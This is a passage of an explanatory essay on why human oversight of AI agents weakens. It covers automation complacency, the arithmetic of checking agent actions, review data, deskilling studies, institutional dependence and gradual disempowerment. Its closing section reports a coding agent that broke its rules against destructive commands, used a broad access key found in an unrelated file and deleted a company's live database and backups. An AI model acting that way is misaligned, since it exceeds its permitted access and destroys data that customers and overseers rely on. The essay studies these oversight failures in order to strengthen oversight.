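where both times run from the day the fix comes out. If attackers need ten days to build an attack and a company installs fixes after 14, it is exposed for four days. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 13 days, although it has become no slower.

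Finding flaws faster produces more fixes, so people who are slow to install them can fall further behind. Disclosures of flaws and attacks on them nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Google figures reported by NTN24. After the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared, most of them probably written by AI. Defenders had to check which ones worked while also looking for real break-ins.

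Automatic updates shorten *t*(install), but an update can break a payment system, so many companies test fixes first. Other precautions don't require a fix. The weaknesses they address include two of the NCSC's examples, forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs. These might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find them in minutes. Deleting an unused key prevents attackers from using it, whether their model is open or closed.

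## Why people stop checking

Agents can do damage without an attacker. An agent may misread a request, delete the wrong files or write code that fails months later. The usual safeguard is a person who checks its work before it takes effect, but people tend to check less carefully the longer an agent works well. This is partly a lapse of attention and partly a sensible use of time, and an observer cannot easily tell the two apart.

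### Attention and steady reliability

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before language models. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and proposes a joint explanation for two failures, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means watching a machine less closely than its faults require. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a programmer to approve a deletion because the agent recommended it (an error of commission) or to overlook a security hole because the agent's summary didn't mention it (an error of omission).

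People pay less attention to a machine when its errors are rare, its reliability is steady and other work competes for their time. All three conditions hold for a developer who starts an agent and turns to her email. She would remember to watch the agent if it failed every few minutes, but after five hundred correct actions in a row, she concludes that watching achieves nothing.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice didn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affected teams, so adding a second reviewer may help less than one would hope.

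The review is from 2010, and a pilot watching a few familiar instruments has a different job from someone reading an agent's commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked their permission before acting. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the agent's permission requests. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it followed 50 or more other requests.

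The drop looks like fading attention. Fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next will be harmless too, but they don't make a plainly dangerous command any safer to approve. Some of the drop may have another cause, since people who click quickly also get through more requests. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been more careless than people are with their own projects. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, and a low human score supported that decision. Even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

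### When a check isn't worth making

A tired reviewer and a busy one may both click "approve", but the busy one may have a good reason. A check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent's action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and an error takes ten hours to fix. Each check then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 600 minutes, or about half a minute. If the check takes a minute, the user is better off skipping it. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day will still make about one error a day, but this doesn't prove that anyone has been careless, because checking every action would take almost 17 hours a day and save only about eight.

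With these figures, checking is worthwhile only if more than about one action in 480 is wrong. Improving an agent past that point can have odd results, because a user who checks only when it is worthwhile will stop. The table compares two agents, each taking 1,000 actions for such a user.

| | Agent wrong 0.3% of the time | Agent wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 3 | 1 |
| Average saving from a one-minute check | 1.4 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
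| Does the user check? | Yes | No |
| Errors that get through | 0.6 | 1 |
| Time spent on checks and repairs | about 23 hours | 10 hours |

The better agent makes a third as many errors, but more errors get through because nobody checks its work. The user is still much better off, though others may not be. If the errors only waste her own time, the trade is worthwhile, but if they delete customers' records, the customers were safer with the worse agent.

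The calculation also differs between employee and employer. A check takes only the developer's own time, but colleagues and customers may bear most of the loss it could prevent. If he bears a tenth of that loss, a careful check saves him about three seconds on average.

People can also save time by checking less carefully. Suppose a user glances at each request for three seconds and catches 13.6% of errors, the average tester's rate in Anthropic's experiment. At the same error rate and loss, each glance saves about five seconds, so it's worth making. The careful one-minute check would save another 24 seconds but take 57 seconds longer, so her best policy is to skim. If her catch rate then drops to 5%, as it did late in the testers' sessions, the glance saves less than two seconds and she may as well switch the requests off. Inattention and rational calculation reinforce each other, since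 a person who has stopped paying attention is right to think that her checks achieve little.

### Rare disasters

In the example, every error lost the user ten hours. Suppose instead that one error in 100 destroys something that would take 10,000 hours to restore, while the other 99 still lose ten hours each. The average loss rises to about 110 hours. The one-minute check now saves more than five minutes on average, so the user should check every action.

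She is unlikely to learn this from experience. The disaster happens once in 100,000 actions, so someone who approves 100 a day will work for about four years, on average, before seeing one. Until then, every skipped check seems to have saved a minute. A company with 100 such developers would see a disaster about every two weeks, so it can learn this if it keeps count.

Even at these stakes, an inattentive check takes more time than it saves. If the reviewer spends a minute but catches only 13.6% of errors, she saves about 54 seconds.

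### What users approve

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because if one request in 1,000 were wrong, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval. They probably reject many of them because they prefer a different approach, not because they found a mistake, but the rejections do show that the same people read some of what they are asked to approve. Checking a plan may also be a better use of their attention than checking a single command, because a plan determines many later actions.

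The 97% covers only requests that people still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with requests switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic found that the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

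An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined how approval habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The software asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have kept the requests on only because they hadn't found the setting to turn them off.

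### Do experienced users watch instead?

The same study also has evidence that points the other way. Experienced users approve fewer actions individually, but they interrupt more. People with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between two user messages), compared with about 9% for more experienced people. Anthropic's interpretation is that new users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters.

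The Decoder was less impressed and stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The reasons people gave for interrupting also leave room for doubt. Claude sorted these reasons from a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they supply missing context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

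Longer turns could also explain the rise in interruptions. If experienced users' turns last twice as long as newcomers', they have twice as long to interrupt, and an increase from 5% to 9% of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely anyone is watching.

Outside Claude Code, people appear to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some form in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks run through its public API, but in only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a human when none was involved. A plausible reason for the gap is that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, but the gap is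 still concerning.

The best evidence that people's trust in agents is justified comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If an agent succeeds twice as often, its users have less to correct. However, Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, and these users, who work for the company that makes it, may be unusually good at telling when it has gone wrong.

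### The shortcuts developers take

Usage data records what people click but not what they look at. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience.

Developers did much of the work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. Most then left it alone, and those who watched it work mostly skimmed its log. This fits poorly with Anthropic's description of experienced users who monitor actively, but the interviewees had a reasonable explanation. They handed over small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait and inspect the result. One of them also found that correcting an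 agent midway didn't get it back on track, and he had to stop it and start again.

Inspecting the result turned out to be hard. The developers hadn't written the code, so they understood it less well and read it more slowly, and there was a great deal of it. Each time they asked for a correction they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else. In the terms of the inequality, *c* had gone up. They brought it down with four shortcuts:

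- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the summary or the agent's stated reasons for anything odd.
- In unfamiliar territory, they trusted the agent.

Each of these saves time but lowers *d*. An agent can depart from its plan, and tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. The last shortcut is the most worrying, because people rely on the agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when they agreed. That helps if the two make different mistakes, but attacks that fooled one model in the hijacking competitions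 often fooled others, and models may share ordinary errors too.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this behavior as bounded rationality rather than laziness. Bounded rationality is the economist's term for settling on a good-enough choice when time and information are short. Some developers did check more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line.

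Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each habit is. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 spoke about the agents of mid-2025. But these were skilled people who could run the product to see whether it worked, whereas a clerk who uses an agent to prepare tax filings has no test suite to check them with.

### Twice the code

Supervision can weaken across a whole company even if nobody becomes more trusting. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told his engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the firm's records for 802 developers from January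 2024 to April 2026.

The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI tools contributed little code at the start but were responsible for about 90% of pull requests by the end. Because other things also changed at the firm, He and colleagues attribute only a gain of about 1.5 times to AI with reasonable confidence. They also looked for signs that people were gaming the target, such as splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found none. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61.

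The firm's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but its pool of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

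These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number that people commented on also rose, from 39 to about 65. But the typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, and handled most of the extra load by approving more changes without comment.

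That pattern fits a shortage of time better than growing trust in AI. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. If reviewers had simply come to trust AI, we would expect its code to get fewer reviews and questions than human work. Reviewers examined a smaller share of all code, but when they did examine AI code, they were at least as thorough as with other code.

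Larger samples are broadly consistent with this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, and finds that human review declines as signs of AI automation increase. AI-assisted changes were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a review. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, which suggests that much of it comes from a few very productive people whose work gets little review. Comments per thousand lines also fell for human-written code.

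In open-source projects, much AI-written code has no recorded reviewer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no review activity on 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, and *On Autopilot?* (2026) found no outside review or comment on 79% of merged changes that people had made with AI help. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace, so both figures may overstate the share that nobody read. Some open-source projects also reviewed little code before AI arrived. The software firm's records are better evidence because they cover the same organisation before and after AI arrived.

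### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden decline in the firm's code, though one might expect it to have got worse if the missing reviews had mattered. The share of pull requests accepted stayed roughly level, slipping from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. Developers were not especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks.

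This is evidence against the most pessimistic view. A firm that tripled its output and cut human review that far would soon have noticed if much of the new code had been broken. It also suggests that some of the old reviews caught very little, in which case the firm was right to drop them.

The acceptance rate is the least informative measure because it depends on the reviewers' own decisions. If they become more lenient, it can stay level while quality falls. Reverts are more informative, but somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and nothing draws attention to a security hole that nobody has exploited. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without records of what each fix repaired, they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. They acknowledge that their measures miss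 defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain.

The flat rates are also what we would expect from the earlier arithmetic. If most errors are minor and a few are disastrous, people can learn a good deal about the minor ones from two weeks or even ten months of ordinary results, but almost nothing about the disastrous ones.

### Telling trust from overreliance

Overreliance means depending on a system more than its reliability warrants. Establishing it requires knowing how reliable the system was, as well as whether people checked it less. Bus passengers don't inspect the brakes before boarding, but this isn't overreliance, because bus brakes rarely fail.

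The fall from 17% to 5% within the testers' sessions is the hardest evidence here to explain as justified trust, since the commands were just as dangerous at the end as at the start. The rise in automatic approval over hundreds of sessions is much more ambiguous, because users learned during that time what the agent does well, and better models came out. To find out whether their trust was justified, Anthropic would need to know how often the actions that users no longer check are wrong, and whether that rate falls as quickly as the checking does.

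It would also help to know whether people check more carefully as *p* × *L* rises, as someone with well-placed trust should. Two of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seem to have done this. One read every line because the code belonged to a larger system, and the other let the agent work freely on prototypes. Those who trusted the agent with unfamiliar work did the opposite, and perhaps so did the customers whose involvement dropped on complex tasks. Both groups seem to have checked less where checking was difficult, which is often where mistakes are most likely.

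The software firm could find out more directly by taking a random sample of the changes that would otherwise go through without human review, giving half of them to skilled reviewers with enough time, and tracing faults in both halves for a year or more. If the reviewers found almost nothing, and the unreviewed half caused no more trouble than the reviewed half, the firm was right to stop checking. The sample would have to be large to provide any evidence about rare disasters, and the reviewers would need to be people who still write enough code to recognise a bad change. The firm would also have to count its customers' losses, because a developer's time sheet won't include them.

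## Loss of skill and dependence on agents

People who have stopped checking an agent's work can start again only if they still know what to look for. Skills fade without practice, and people who start their careers working with agents may never learn them. An organisation can also become unable to work without an agent as experienced staff leave and its old procedures go out of date.

### The operator's lost practice

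In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in factories and aircraft. She starts with designers who think human operators are unreliable and automate as much of the operators' work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designers couldn't automate, and they also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

An operator who only monitors an automated process stops practising the skills he needs to take over, and an emergency demands more skill than usual. An experienced operator brings a chemical process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct himself. After enough time spent only watching, the experienced operator works like a beginner again. He may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction.

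The operator's judgement suffers too. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they remember best what they use often. They also need to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time. A programmer who must urgently repair code that an agent has been changing for weeks is in much the same position.

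The first automated plants could rely on people who had once run them by hand, but Bainbridge reports concern that later operators would not have those skills. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

Bainbridge draws on studies of control rooms but doesn't measure how fast skills fade. Some of her argument also applies poorly to AI agents, because a programmer usually has hours rather than seconds to respond and can ask the agent to explain what it did. But a programmer who steps in because the agent made a mistake also has to be able to judge its explanation.

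### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Some of the most direct evidence on skill loss among experienced people comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of performance is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen, so it is an aid and not an agent. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on, and the same doctors worked with and without it.

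The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the change with those performed without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

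However, the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382.

The adenoma detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same centres had achieved before they had AI. Such systems had raised detection by 8.1 percentage points in 20 earlier randomised trials, which suggests that something else also changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because using it had already made the doctors in the comparison groups worse at working without it.

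The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% and accounts for about two-thirds of the overall shortfall. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Centres that started with the highest rates fell the most, as one would expect if their early lead was partly luck.

Three months also seems a short time for a doctor with decades of practice to forget how to search. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who were used to AI became less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the effect is closer to automation bias than to lost ability, and might wear off quickly.

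van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, prefer to call it "skill reallocation". When a machine takes over part of the search, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The letter says this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. That is a fair point about hospitals where the AI is always on. In the Polish centres it was off for nearly half the later examinations, and those patients gained nothing from the reallocation that the study could measure.

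In their reply, three of the original researchers said the study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter. A study by Okumura and others suggests the opposite effect, and an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results "a reassuring signal". Using AI may have made the doctors in the Polish study less effective when working without it, but the study can't separate that effect from a change in patients.

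### Learning with an assistant

Experiments on learning can randomly assign people to use AI, which removes much of this doubt. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to write two short programs with it, and half had access to a chat assistant that could produce the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

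The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points (p = 0.01). Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme behind the research, gives the averages as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The largest gap was in debugging, or working out why code fails. The group without AI made more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group was not clearly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

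Results varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
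| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may already have been better learners. But the pattern fits Bainbridge's view that people learn by working on a problem themselves.

The participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could. A programmer who expects to maintain the code for years has more reason to study it. The participants also took the quiz right after the task, so it couldn't show whether the gap would last or close with further practice.

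### When the agent writes the code

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because people would spend less time thinking about what to ask. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested something close to this with 54 computer science students. Each student had 50 minutes to build a web-based variation on tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files directly. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic fragments of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

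The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, a difference researchers conventionally call large. Beginners with an agent understood their code less well than more skilled students did, but the code was just as accurate, so an employer who looked only at the finished website couldn't tell the two groups apart.

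Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically by moving on to the next prompt. The groups had only seven and six students, and those who reviewed file by file also knew more at the start. Even they scored below the average for the chatbot group. Reading an agent's work the way these students did may therefore teach less than doing the work.

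In the last part of the experiment, which resembled an outage, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the restricted chatbot. The former agent users did slightly better than the others because they started from more complete code. They did worse only after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of that code. The adjustment helps explain the result, but it removes a real benefit of the agent, since someone who loses an agent after one afternoon still has the code it wrote. In this test, having that code roughly made up for understanding it less.

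The balance might change after a year, when the code is far larger and its owner has understood little of it from the start. The experiment was too short to test this. It also had no group without AI, so the results compare two kinds of AI help. The students recognised that they understood less with the agent but still preferred it. One asked what the point of learning was "when the AI can build it out for you".

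### Which skills still matter?

That student's question raises the hardest objection to worries about deskilling. Few people can still do long division quickly, and society has not suffered much. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar comparison with calculators and autopilot.

Someone who relies on an agent may still need the skill it replaces, both to catch its errors and to carry on when the service stops. Most people can safely let their arithmetic decline because a pocket calculator almost never gets a sum wrong and still works if its maker goes bankrupt. Agents make more mistakes, and many run on a supplier's computers.

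Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly because an AI query or web search can easily fix syntax errors. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise an AI system. The objection is therefore right about remembering commands but weaker about debugging, where the AI group fell furthest behind.

Losing that ability also makes checking less worthwhile. In the earlier example of the one-minute check, if the reviewer catches only 50% of errors instead of 80%, checking is worth the time only when more than one action in 300 is wrong, rather than one in 480. She then checks less, gets less practice and may become even worse at catching errors.

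None of this shows that a whole profession is losing its skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can't measure learning across the economy, and that records of AI use cover many people without showing what they learn. The paper explicitly does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

### How an institution loses its way back

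Chan and co-authors warned in 2024 that agents may become hard to switch off. This could happen without anyone making a foolish decision. For example, an insurer might have 20 clerks who each settle 20 claims a day, then buy an agent that can settle all 400 more cheaply.

At first the clerks stay on to handle unusual cases, and the insurer could return to the old system within a day. But the clerks are out of practice with ordinary claims and would now settle only 15 a day each, so the old system would already be slower and more expensive than before.

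Then 16 clerks leave and the insurer doesn't replace them. Nobody updates the manual or trains new staff. If the agent stopped, the remaining four clerks could settle 60 claims a day, and another 340 would pile up each day.

Competitors make the same change and cut their prices, so an insurer that went back to human clerks would have to charge more than its rivals or lose money. It also couldn't easily hire experienced clerks, because no other insurer is training them. If several insurers use the same supplier, an outage at that supplier stops them all at once, and customers have nowhere else to go.

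Suppose the insurer discovers that the agent wrongly refuses 2% of claims, or eight a day. In the first month it could have switched the agent off and gone back to its clerks. Now it must choose between eight wrong refusals and 340 unsettled claims a day. Even if a delay is only a twentieth as bad as a wrong refusal and the clerks never make mistakes, switching the agent off would do less harm only if the agent got more than about 4% of claims wrong. The insurer therefore tolerates a fault it would once have considered unacceptable.

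Keeping the 16 clerks as a reserve might cost $800,000 a year. If a long outage costs the insurer $1 million and happens once every five years, the reserve saves the insurer at most $200,000 a year on average. Letting the clerks go is sensible for the insurer, but this calculation leaves out what customers lose while they wait.

There is little direct evidence of how far real organisations have lost skills and come to depend on agents. The software firm that He and colleagues studied had become somewhat dependent on AI tools, which were producing most of its code changes by the time output per developer had doubled. If those tools disappeared, output could fall by half or more, and the remaining developers would have to maintain a lot of code that no colleague had reviewed. But the firm still employed hundreds of programmers, so it could recover more easily than the insurer.

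The Polish centres show a milder kind of dependence. They turned their AI off on set days and kept seeing patients because a doctor was still doing every examination, although detection may have suffered. An organisation that keeps people doing the work with help from AI can therefore withdraw the AI much more easily than one that has handed the work over to it.

### The price of staying in practice

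Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend planned periods with the AI off, and want hospitals to separately measure doctors' performance with and without it.

Practising without AI on real patients can mean missing adenomas. Suppose AI raises detection by the 8.1 points found in the trials. If doctors turned it off for 100 of 1,000 colonoscopies, they would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. If this practice completely prevented a 6-point loss of skill, and unplanned outages affected ten examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 0.6 more patients during those outages. As protection against outages alone, the practice would do more harm than good, even if the benefit of AI were only a third as large.

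Practice makes more sense if it also helps doctors notice when the AI is wrong, since catching its errors would benefit every patient. Practising on a simulator avoids the harm to patients but costs money. Bainbridge also warned that nobody can simulate faults they haven't thought of, so she wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses to particular faults.

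### Power that nobody decided to give away

If many institutions follow the insurer's path, people could lose control of important parts of society even though each decision made sense on its own. Chan and colleagues called this "collective disempowerment" in 2023. They were concerned about collective self-governance, a community's ability to decide together how to run itself.

A government might openly hand a task such as setting taxes to an AI system. People could also lose power gradually, as separate groups each delegate a little more to AI systems to save money. The overall risk might be serious even if each group contributes too little to it to be worried.

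Taking power back could then be difficult. Chan and colleagues point out that it is hard to specify the right goal for such systems, and that even a well-trained one may behave differently in new circumstances. People would also struggle to understand it, because explaining a single decision doesn't reveal the plan behind a long series of them. Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that political authority is legitimate only if people can know the reasons for its decisions. On this view, a tax system nobody understands would be a problem even if the taxes were sensible.

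*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence over society even if no AI system seeks power or rebels. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, create, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems can do these things more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people in another, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

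One objection is that people would notice and resist. Voters keep their votes even if the economy no longer needs their labour, and owners can change what their agents do. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect people and organisations to stay in control and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. This is a strong reply to the idea that delegation must end in disempowerment, but it assumes that people will remain capable of this work, which Bainbridge's argument and the programming experiments give some reason to doubt.

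The argument for gradual disempowerment also depends on AI replacing people across most of society, a much larger change than anything these experiments measured. And if agents reliably obey their owners, power shifts to those owners rather than away from humans altogether.

### Power in the suppliers' hands

Chan and colleagues borrow the term "coding elite" from the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade for the software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who benefit most from control over algorithms. They argue that building more agentic systems depends heavily on computing power and data, which large companies can best afford. As agents take on more work, these companies would gain influence over tasks that software could not previously do, such as running a business.

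Competition limits this power. Open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, and common standards for connecting agents to tools make it easier to change supplier. If a rival offers an equally good agent for $120,000 a year and switching costs $50,000, the insurer's current supplier can't charge much more than $170,000 in the first year without losing the contract. But the insurer still couldn't do without an agent, and switching suppliers wouldn't protect it from a fault that all their models share.

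The two dangers call for somewhat different remedies. If a few companies hold too much power, more public control over AI development would help. Chan and colleagues discuss proposals such as a regulator that approves algorithms before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. If organisations have lost the ability to work without agents, a regulator may be unable to order a faulty agent shut down without stopping an essential service. Chan and colleagues also suggest barring systems above a certain level of agency from sectors such as energy, finance and health care. That would keep people practised in the work where an outage would do the most damage, but society would lose whatever the agents could have done better.

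## Keeping human oversight effective

A law or company rule can require a person to approve what an AI system does, but it can't ensure that the person notices mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm. Seven of the 41 also require human involvement to be "meaningful".

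Green argues that all these rules fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations of an algorithm's advice may not help either, because in some studies they made people trust wrong advice more. But Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors.

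Human oversight that doesn't work can also do harm, because it makes a faulty system easier to adopt and shields the people who chose it from blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then win public approval.

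The officials in these examples had one recommendation to consider at a time. An agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour, so its user is probably even less likely to review each one carefully. If the user clicks "approve" after three seconds and the action causes harm, the developer can also blame the user. However, people can often test an agent's work more easily than a risk score. A programmer can run code that an agent wrote, but nobody can find out what a detained defendant would have done if released.

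### Nine seconds

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its login details didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

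It needed a key to do that, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. In nine seconds, a single request deleted the live data and the backups stored with it. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

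A stop button would not have helped. Someone would have had to be watching, understand the danger and react within nine seconds, which is long enough to read 36 words at 240 words a minute. Once the agent had sent the request, there were no further steps to interrupt. Stop buttons are better suited to harm that builds up, such as an agent sending a thousand wrong emails one after another.

Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion either. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns, without truly understanding the consequences of what they did. The agent's answer is therefore weak evidence of why it acted as it did.

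A limit outside the model would have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could have stored only a key with narrower access, or Railway could have refused to delete live data until a person confirmed through a channel the agent couldn't use, such as a text message. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours. But the agent used an older route meant for automated scripts, which deleted the data at once. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to that route.

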